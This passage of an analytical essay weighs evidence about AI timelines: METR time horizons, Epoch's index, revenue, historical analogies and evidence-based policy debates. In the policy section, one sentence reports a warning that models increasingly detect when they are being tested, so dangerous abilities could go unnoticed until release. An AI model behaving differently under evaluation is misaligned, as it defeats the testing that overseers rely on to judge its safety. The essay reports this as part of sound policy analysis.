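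The fitted curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when the model does better. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks of less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it stayed above 50% for longer tasks. Without them the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. A METR employee, replying to *How to game the METR plot*, says that quite different curves still produce an exponential trend across models.

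METR's human testers also fail some tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 does better than they do up to a task length of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The estimate falls to 36 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. Nobody should believe either number, but the gap between them shows why better human data would be worth paying for.

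Other tests have similar problems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with software tailored to OpenAI's models, but 62.7 per cent with the test's standard software.

### Why one chart is straight and another exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, while METR's horizon has risen exponentially. Both could describe the same progress, though readers often find the first reassuring and the second alarming.

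Epoch estimates a model's ability C from its scores on benchmarks of difficulty D. METR's curve, which relates a model's horizon h to its success on tasks of length t, can take the same form:

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

C in the first equation plays the same role as ln h in the second. Epoch's index therefore behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, and a straight line on its chart corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. According to Naam, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so Epoch's 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The table starts from an arbitrary horizon of 10 minutes.

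| Year | Index points gained | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 14 | 70 minutes |
| 2 | 28 | 8 hours |
| 3 | 42 | 56 hours |

The claim that AI ability is growing exponentially therefore depends partly on the unit. Human time may rise exponentially with difficulty. For example, an adult might need a second for a multiplication that takes a child a minute, and weeks for a problem that a mathematician solves in an hour. If so, each doubling of the horizon is an equal step in difficulty, and AI has been improving at a steady pace. Treating hours as a direct measure of ability also has the odd consequence that a single update, from Claude Opus 4.5 (a horizon of 293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes), would have added more ability than the whole previous history of AI.

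For economic questions, however, hours may be the natural unit, because employers pay for them. The choice of unit also doesn't change a dated forecast, because a trend that reaches a working month in 2027 does so on either chart. Marcus answered the panic over Claude Mythos Preview partly by noting that the model was close to the trend on Epoch's index. This is a fair reply to people who claimed a sudden acceleration, but it doesn't reassure anyone worried about the exponential itself, since staying on that trend means that the horizon keeps doubling.

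The similarity also weakens one piece of evidence for acceleration. Both measures sped up in 2024, but around then both also began to depend more on tests with many steps. If a model's success on each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its score on one-step tasks improves by 5 points, while its score on ten-step tasks rises from 35 to 60 per cent. Steady improvement could look faster once the tests contain longer tasks. Reasoning models may well have caused a real acceleration, but the two measures don't independently confirm it, because both may be distorted in the same way.

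### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's tasks are easy to score and rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure no longer describes current AI. But METR's later work still found a gap between tidy and messy tasks, with performance dropping substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

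The November update by Kinniment and colleagues tried to include more tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These results matter for forecasts of automated research because developers can most easily train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, whereas a good research direction may take months to recognise.

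METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed has the same limitation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the company's index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The plausible range was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

Naam's strongest evidence comes from work inside AI companies. He estimates that models reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, or just over five doublings. If performance on real work improved at the same rate as performance on the benchmarks, it would lag by about two years. Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly and that the gap is growing.

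We can check this roughly with OpenAI's latest figures, from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's success rates. The last two come from fitting METR's type of curve to those rates, a crude calculation from very little data.

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
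| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon for real work doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Both sides could therefore be reading the same data correctly, because models are learning to do longer jobs some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That would be a serious problem for extrapolators who assume the two horizons always rise together, as they have on METR's tasks.

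The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI's staff choose which jobs to give the models. They may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run but 25 per cent of attempts to write code for the systems that run the finished models.

### Revenue, adoption and released products

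Schubert proposes revenue as a measure that needs less theory than any benchmark. He argues that investors may be wrong about AI's future, but people who use it every day and keep paying for it are unlikely to be wrong about its present value. A fast-growing software company's growth rate typically falls by a third to a half each time its revenue doubles, according to figures quoted in the discussion of his essay, but Anthropic's growth rate rose in early 2026.

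Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful but poor evidence of how general its abilities are. Bouchard points out that narrow products can also earn a lot of money. Revenue can also rise because a company takes customers from a rival or because each job uses more computing. At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents cost about $2,400 a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September, but this doesn't show that the researcher's work became 62 per cent more valuable. When prices fall, revenue can understate how much AI has improved, because customers may get much more for the same money.

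The number of firms that use AI is also hard to interpret. A survey could count a firm that has reorganised its work around AI and a firm where a few employees use it to draft letters as equal adopters. Surveys can miss employees who use AI without telling their employer. Even where AI helps, profits may not rise if competitors adopt the same tools.

Comparing the code that programmers write with the products they release would come closer to measuring what customers get. Coding is only part of the work of making a product, as it is of doing research, so faster coding needn't make either much faster. Suppose coding is a third of the work of making an app, and AI makes it three times faster. A developer could then release only about 29 per cent more apps, even if the tool is as good at coding as its maker says. If releases rose by that much but downloads didn't rise at all, boosters would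 find the result harder to explain, because it would suggest that people didn't want much of the extra software.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* why useful tools can take so long to change an economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate inventing new AI methods from building useful applications, and both from getting people and organisations to adopt those applications. Researchers can improve a method in months. A company then has to turn it into a product that works reliably in a particular setting, and its customers have to change how they train staff, divide up work and handle mistakes. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades.

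On this view, METR's chart could be accurate and still be little help in predicting when AI will transform the economy, because it tracks progress at the invention stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that transformation to take decades. They argue that people adopt technology most slowly where errors are dangerous, such as in medicine, and that faster laboratory progress doesn't remove this limit.

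Extrapolators sometimes make the weak reply that hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots within a few years. This is weak because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't reorganised a business. A much better reply is that the most important customer for AI may be the company that builds it. An AI laboratory can invent a method, turn it into a tool and start using it the same week, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. At OpenAI, agent work per researcher has grown elevenfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work each day. If AI speeds up AI research, progress could accelerate long before most firms have changed anything. Criminals can also use AI to break into computers before it is widely adopted.

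Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against forecasts of rapid change across the whole economy, but much weaker against forecasts of what might happen inside a few companies. Even in those companies, heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee faster discovery. OpenAI's specialists said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people, although one said an agent had suggested important ones.

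### What a measure acceptable to both sides would need

Witkin and METR's own researchers agree on many of the faults, which suggests what a better measure would look like. An independent party would draw tasks at random from real jobs before anyone knew how well AI could do them. If the testers chose only tasks that a computer could score, sceptics would reject the results. If a company's employees chose new tasks each month, nobody could tell whether scores rose because the models had improved or because the tasks had become easier. A fixed random sample, with some tasks held back to prevent training on them, would avoid both problems.

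People who knew the background would do the same tasks as the AI, with a strong reason to finish quickly. Reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an AI had produced the work would judge whether it was usable as delivered. The testers would publish results at several success rates, count the human time spent on instructions, checking and repairs, and decide how to treat cheating before seeing any scores.

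Marcus has named an existing test that comes fairly close, the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online freelance work an AI can do. In May he predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20 per cent, and perhaps under 10. Extrapolators could add predictions too, including how fast the score should rise. A low score that kept doubling would then count in their favour.

Such a measure would be expensive for long tasks. If 300 people each did one task that takes a working month, at $100 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $5 million, and one attempt per task wouldn't show how much people differ. An AI company could easily afford that, but METR also has to find people with the right skills and design tasks that models haven't seen. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the incomplete human data behind two of METR's current task sets took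 several researcher-years to collect.

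## The demand for tangible research instead of speculation

Even a perfect benchmark would measure only existing AI systems, while much of the argument is about systems nobody has built. Many sceptics refuse to discuss what such systems might do until they see results instead of projections. This is often ordinary scientific caution. But people who ask for results may want a working demonstration, a worked-out mechanism or a measured trend, and each can establish something different.

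### What each kind of evidence can establish

A working demonstration proves that something is possible, as the Wright brothers' flight did for powered flight in December 1903, although many people took years to believe it. But nobody could tell from a 12-second flight whether aircraft would ever carry passengers across an ocean at a price they could afford. And anyone who needs years to prepare for a technology can't wait for a demonstration before starting.

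A worked-out mechanism can come much earlier. In the same year as the Wrights' flight, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, the rocket must weigh about 23 times as much with fuel as without. So readers of Tsiolkovsky could know, 54 years before Sputnik, that spaceflight broke no law of physics and roughly what engineers would have to achieve, but not whether or when anyone would manage it.

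Forecasters can use a trend to estimate when something will happen without knowing the mechanism, but they need something to measure. The number of satellites in orbit was zero until 1957, so a forecaster in 1950 would have had to chart something else, such as how high rockets had flown, and then argue that it was relevant to satellites. AI forecasters do the same when they use the length of programming tasks that AI can complete to predict automated research.

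### Drexler and Smalley

Nanotechnologists had this argument two decades ago. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, machines that would position reactive molecules precisely enough to build almost anything, including more assemblers. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such machines were physically impossible. In *Nanotechnology*, Baum (2003) introduced four letters the two men exchanged in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

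Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need fingers to control the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit in such a small space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, make precise products without them.

Smalley then argued that the comparison weakened Drexler's case. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He said that if Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that needed no water, Drexler should explain it.

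Drexler answered by describing a factory in which conveyors would carry molecules to one another and positioning devices would hold them at the right angle, so that each came into contact only with the intended molecule. He cited the standard theory of reaction rates to argue that such a machine could perform a million or more steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together produces the wrong reaction most of the time, and said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work.

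This was a good question. A drawing printed with the letters shows one proposed reaction, in which a device adds carbon to a structure by pushing, twisting and pulling. One reaction is far from being a manufacturing technology, and Drexler's letters describe the machinery in much more detail than the chemistry.

But Smalley claimed more than his question could support. He took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as implicit agreement, and he wanted chemists to assure children that self-replicating machines of this kind would never exist. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, was too generous to Drexler in 2004. It treated the lack of a sustained scientific case against him as a point in his favour, though few chemists had tried to make one.

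Drexler had asked for an independent review, and a committee of the US National Research Council provided one in 2006. It concluded that theorists could make calculations about such systems, but that nobody could yet reliably predict their speed, error rates or the range of reactions they could perform. It recommended funding experiments. Chemists have since built molecules that assemble short chains of other molecules, but nobody has built anything like Drexler's factory. Smalley had once said that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Drexler reminded him of this remark in his first letter, and so far the first half of it fits molecular assemblers well.

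### When "if" turns into "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that ethicists were wasting their time on technologies as remote as these. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how speakers turn a bare possibility into a present concern. They begin with "if" and a technology that might never exist, then move to a consequence that demands attention now. In Nordmann's clearest example, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some enthusiasts drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, although nobody has shown that the research can succeed.

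Nordmann thought exponential charts were the most persuasive way to make the "if" disappear. He quoted the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through electrodes in the brain. The best speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, around four years later. According to the minutes, such devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann answered that no existing trend led from operating a device by concentrating hard to communicating thoughts at the speed of speech.

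Later results show that the workshop's date was too early, but that the technology came much closer to natural speech than Nordmann gave his readers reason to expect. In 2023 two American teams used implanted electrodes to turn attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. If a word has five letters, 62 words a minute is about 60 times the speed in Nordmann's example. The speed had doubled every 11 months between 2002 and 2006, but after that each doubling took nearly three years on average. Nordmann was right that the technology wouldn't involve reading thoughts, because these devices pick up the brain's instructions to the muscles used in speaking.

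He didn't reject every trend. With global warming, he argued, the public and politicians first convinced themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and the forecast needed no scientific breakthrough. He also thought ethical attention was scarce, so time spent on immortality took it away from problems people already had.

One of Nordmann's targets was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption. Nordmann accused Bostrom of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. Bostrom's wording left him partly open to this criticism, but he concluded only that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, which hardly anyone in 2026 would call far-fetched.

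The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was a red herring. If ethicists waited for technologies to arrive, she argued, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they decided what to develop. Ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, and a sufficiently terrible outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely. In terms of costs and benefits, preparation is worthwhile when

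p × L × r > c

where p is the probability of the outcome, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the loss that preparation would prevent, and c the cost. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss. It is then worth spending up to $1 billion on a measure that would prevent a tenth of that loss.

Roache's argument is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a scenario just for being speculative. But Nordmann could ask where the 1 per cent came from. If the true probability is one in a million, the same measure is worth only $100,000, and no experiment can show which probability is right before the technology exists. The value of r is just as doubtful, since people who prepare very early for a machine they don't understand may prepare for the wrong one.

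### Rutherford and Szilard

People who defend early speculation often point to atomic energy, as Drexler did when he compared his work to calculations about chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. A team in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942.

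Rutherford had a sound reason for his view. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing protons at them. A lithium nucleus that reacted gave out about 17 million electronvolts, and each proton carried about half a million, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a reaction. The energy released, as a share of the energy put in, was therefore

17 / (0.5 × 100,000,000) ≈ 0.0000003

Rutherford was right about that method, but Szilard thought of a different one. If every reaction released neutrons that set off two more reactions, about 80 generations would split nearly every atom in a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this. He tried several without success, and by December 1938 he was so discouraged that he offered to give up his patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms split.

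This case shows that an expert can be right about every known method and still be wrong about the result. It also shows that waiting for a demonstration can leave little time to respond. A government that ignored chain reactions until the Chicago reactor worked would have had 32 months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

This case was picked after its outcome was known, so it can't show how often such speculation comes true. Hardly anyone remembers the physicists whose ideas for new sources of energy failed. Sceptics have vivid stories of their own, such as the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission telling science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter.

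### Who is being cautious about AI?

For a long time, sceptics about AI could reasonably claim to be the cautious side. Schubert calls their attitude epistemic conservatism, the view that beliefs about transformative technology should rest on solid evidence such as clear trends, not on vague hunches and fragile chains of argument. He has some sympathy with this view, and thinks it may have favoured long timelines five or ten years ago but now favours short or medium ones, because forecasters have real trends to extend.

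He contrasts today's evidence with *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, and she used biology as a guide. One of her reference points was the computing that a human brain does while its owner grows up. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and growing up takes about a billion seconds (a little over 30 years), the total is

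10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Another reference point was all the computing done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹. Others lay between the two. She gave each a weight, projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, and got a median date of around 2052.

The two extremes differ by 17 orders of magnitude. If better chips and better algorithms each halve the cost of a result every two and a half years, closing that gap takes about 70 years. As Schubert points out, preferring one biological comparison to another could therefore move the forecast by decades. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the smaller figure, yet GPT-4 didn't transform the economy. Cotra had allowed for this by giving that reference point little weight, though choosing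 the weight also required judgment.

Schubert thinks METR's time horizon and AI companies' revenue both involve fewer debatable assumptions. He concludes that the trends could break, and that governments could decide to slow AI down, but that people who predict a break can no longer claim to be the cautious ones.

This is convincing against people who dismiss every short timeline as armchair speculation. It is less convincing as a reason to expect transformative AI soon, because "conservative" can describe either a method or a conclusion. Relying on measured trends is a conservative method, even if the trends lead somewhere extraordinary. But expecting the next 20 years to resemble the last 20 is a conservative conclusion, and it can also be based on a measured trend. American output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.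 If AI revenue keeps multiplying, that much older trend will have to break, and we can't decide which of the two should give way from epistemic conservatism alone.

Schubert also discusses a Forecasting Research Institute survey that points the other way. Economists in the survey considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperformed the best people in research, coding and leadership and could do nearly all physical tasks. Even then, they expected the economy to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. Schubert gives this little weight because he doubts that the economists had thought much about AI or taken the scenario fully seriously. He may be right, since it is hard to picture almost normal growth in a world with such machines. But a conservative needs a strong reason to set aside what experts say, and his is partly a guess about what they were thinking.

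### Whether the demand moved

Extrapolators could fairly complain if sceptics asked for trends and then, once they had them, asked for something else. The replies to Schubert's essay offer some evidence that this happens. Yarrow Bouchard objected to extrapolating revenue without knowing its cause, which was a demand for a mechanism. Bouchard also asked whether the time-horizon study by MIT's FutureTech group would be peer reviewed.

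These are reasonable things to want, and nothing in the exchange suggests that Bouchard had ever said a trend would be enough. When a sceptic seems to have changed the terms, the demands often come from several people with different standards. Ben West, another participant, credited sceptics with mostly changing their minds as the evidence came in, but added that some now claimed never to have believed in long timelines.

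A researcher who knows the FutureTech group expected peer review to take one to two years. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double three to six times in that period, so anyone who accepts only reviewed studies will always be judging old systems. Bouchard suggested paying an outside expert $500 or $1,000 to review the study at once, if anyone's view really depended on it.

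A demand for evidence is unreasonable when no evidence could satisfy it. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the detailed critique of METR's methods, told a reader that METR's graph should change people's views by "zero". Taken literally, this means METR would have been just as likely to find such a steep rise if AI systems had stopped improving at programming. His criticisms are good reasons to change one's views only a little, but they don't justify disregarding the graph entirely.

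### Results that people still dispute

Demonstrations from AI laboratories have not ended arguments either. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and narrowed them down to 20 candidates. Next to one of the genes, an agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human researchers gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments.

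Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings, but for three of those years it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre says he is concerned that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Mestre's work played any part.

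The announcement contained several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would test it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated pattern is real | Another search of the same kind of data | Mestre says his group had found it too |
| Claude found it without anyone's earlier work | Exact instructions, logs and training data | Anthropic says so, but its report left out the exact instructions |
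| It was new to science | Publications and dated laboratory records | Anthropic knew of no earlier publication; Mestre claims an unpublished discovery |
| It could be used to edit genes | Laboratory experiments | Function still unknown |

No journal had reviewed the results, but outside scientists thought the finding deserved further work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*) that the results were interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing.

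The second claim matters most for the argument about AI's abilities. If Claude found the pattern independently, the result would be impressive even if Mestre had found it first, because the model couldn't have copied an unpublished result. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre's group first mentioned the system. Success would make his explanation much less likely, though failure might only mean the older model was weaker.

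Mathematics should produce fewer disputes, because anyone with enough skill can check a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

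A Lean proof removes most doubt about the reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and judge whether the result is new and worth having. At one working week per manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take about 15 years of expert work, so some will remain unreviewed for some time. Credit is also in dispute. The Irish Times reports that after OpenAI said it had solved a long-standing problem, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution.

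Still, these disputes are narrower than those about trends, and people can resolve them. Biologists will find out what the enzyme does, and mathematicians will find the mistakes in the proofs. But those answers won't show how soon AI could run a research programme on its own. In the enzyme work, people chose the database and the kind of enzyme to look for, and choosing the question is much of what a scientist does.

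### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Governments can't put off every decision until such questions are settled. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. According to the report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, AI progress could plausibly stall, continue at its present pace or speed up dramatically by 2030.

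Slow lawmaking makes the dilemma worse. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. In those 40 months, METR's time horizon would have doubled nearly six times even at the older rate of once every seven months. Demonstrations may also come late or not at all. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

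In 2024 the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based AI policy". They argued that policymakers should adopt highly committal policies only if the evidence for the risks meets a high standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar language that year when he vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced models. There is a good case for this view because a badly aimed rule can be hard to repeal, and it takes attention from harms that are already well documented, which was also Nordmann's worry.

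Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. AI companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study whatever is easiest to measure. A long record without accidents can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after nine successful flights. They add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades, and that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

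The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks because the industry was denying evidence that already existed. By 1965, researchers had followed tens of thousands of smokers and counted the deaths. Nobody has comparable data on the most extreme risks from AI. People can demand evidence in bad faith, as the tobacco industry did, but that doesn't mean everyone who demands it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Ignorance about the risks can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information. The researchers list 15 process measures, including registration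 of the largest models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one.

They probably underestimate the burden of registration. They describe its main drawback as some unnecessary paperwork, but a regulator that collects hundreds of risk assessments also needs staff who can tell a good one from a bad one. Even so, much of the disagreement was about emphasis. In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group recommended several of the same measures, including testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers.

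The later proposal also recommends if-then protocols, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond to particular evidence. These protocols keep the "if" that Nordmann accused others of dropping. Suppose a law required outside auditors at any company whose models completed a month-long research project unaided in an independent test. A sceptic who thinks that is decades away could support the law because it would cost companies almost nothing until then, and an extrapolator could support it because the rule would be ready when needed. They would still have to agree on the test and pay someone to run it every few months.

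## How the public argument over AI timelines proceeds

People usually start public arguments about AI timelines with a chart and seldom agree on a test first. The arguments then follow a fairly predictable sequence. The replies to Stefan Schubert's essay of 7 May 2026 went through almost all of it in less than three weeks.

### One exchange, move by move

Schubert opened with METR's chart and AI companies' revenue, and put the burden of proof on anyone who expected revenue growth to slow dramatically. Yarrow Bouchard replied on 10 May that the revenue was also compatible with an investment bubble, or with useful but narrow products that won't lead to AGI soon. Bouchard also quoted critical verdicts on METR's chart from Marcus, Davis and Witkin, but did not give their reasons.

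Less than seven hours later another participant, Matrice Jacobine, offered more charts, from groups that had measured time horizons on different tasks. Bouchard wondered whether one of those groups, MIT's FutureTech, had ever published a peer-reviewed paper. Peter Slattery answered that it had published many, some in leading journals such as *Science*. The participants then wrote more about the group's reputation and how to get its study reviewed than about its findings.

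On 13 May a participant called JoshYou raised revenue again, pointing out that Anthropic's had tripled in one quarter. Bouchard replied with Deutsch's remark about the wizard and asked what was causing the growth and what would sustain it. Another opponent cited Lindy's law. Bouchard rejected it as a default assumption and proposed a bet.

These moves are all legitimate, but each one changed the subject. The participants began with whether AI was improving quickly, then argued about whether METR had measured it properly, whether growth would continue, and what to assume if nobody could tell. Hardly anyone said how much an answer had changed their mind. One participant called a comment of Bouchard's "impressively daft" and another doubted Bouchard's good faith, though others objected to the rudeness. The forum's staff had limited Bouchard's ability to reply, so readers couldn't assume that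 Bouchard had conceded the points left unanswered.

The most useful replies were narrower and dealt with the survey in which economists imagined very rapid AI progress by 2030 and still forecast annual growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050. Kevin Kuruc suggested that the same economists might expect about 1.75 per cent without AI, so their forecast could mean that AI doubles the growth rate. The economists also forecast that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 61 to 55 per cent. Schubert had called this fall slight, but Jacob Peacock pointed out that the Covid shock had lowered the share by only about three points. David Mathers noted that economists who expect modest growth even from machines that can do any job aren't saying that such machines are far off. If these three are right, the survey is much less of a problem for short timelines than Schubert had thought.

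### The bets that nobody took

Bouchard proposed two bets on Anthropic's annualised revenue, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its current pace. Bouchard would win one if the figure was below $125 billion at the end of 2026, and the other if it was below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. The suggested stake was $20, paid to a charity of the winner's choice. Nobody in the discussion accepted either these bets or Vasco Grilo's offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

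The latest figures come from the filings Anthropic made before it sold shares to the public in November. Annualised revenue was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow from there for Bouchard to lose.

| Deadline | Bouchard loses at | Growth needed from October's level |
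|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | $125 billion | 24% a month |
| 1 June 2027 | $200 billion | 14% a month |

Revenue grew by 14 per cent in October, so Bouchard will probably win the first bet. The second is much harder to call. Seven more months like October would bring the figure to about $204 billion. But if Reuters' source was right that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July, growth in August and September averaged less than 5 per cent a month. At that pace, it would reach only about $110 billion.

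The extrapolation that Bouchard mocked has nevertheless done well so far. Annualised revenue was $30 billion at the start of April. Growth at the three-year average rate would have taken it to about $91 billion by the end of October, only 12 per cent above the real figure. More cautious forecasts fared worse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* put investors' forecasts for the end of the year at about $74 billion, which Anthropic passed in October. If annualised revenue rises by only $10 billion a month, it will pass $150 billion around the end of May 2027. The leaked company projection that Bouchard cited gave that figure for 2029.

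Bouchard later looked for someone to bet on Anthropic's revenue in the first or second quarter of 2027, estimating that the old trend implied $70 billion to $80 billion and asking people to check the calculation. The estimate was too high, since the trend behind the $125 billion figure implies about $40 billion in the first quarter and $64 billion in the second. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

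Bouchard may have found no takers partly because his opponents hadn't made the claim he wanted to bet on. JoshYou had called it "stupid" to project the latest pace over the rest of the year, and expected only that once the boom had slowed, Anthropic would still be growing by more than 100 per cent a year. A bet on whether revenue would double between mid-2027 and mid-2028 would have come closer to their disagreement. Even that bet would only settle a question about sales, so neither side would have to change its views about AGI.

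### Walls and takeoffs

Journalists and commentators often discuss the same disagreement in the terms Axios used in 2025. Sceptics fear that AI will hit a "wall" and set off a financial collapse, while optimists envision a "takeoff" in which AI models improve themselves. Opinion about which is closer has tended to shift with the latest model release.

| Date | Event | Common reaction |
|---|---|---|
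| November 2024 | Press reports that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved less than earlier ones | A wall; OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "there is no wall" |
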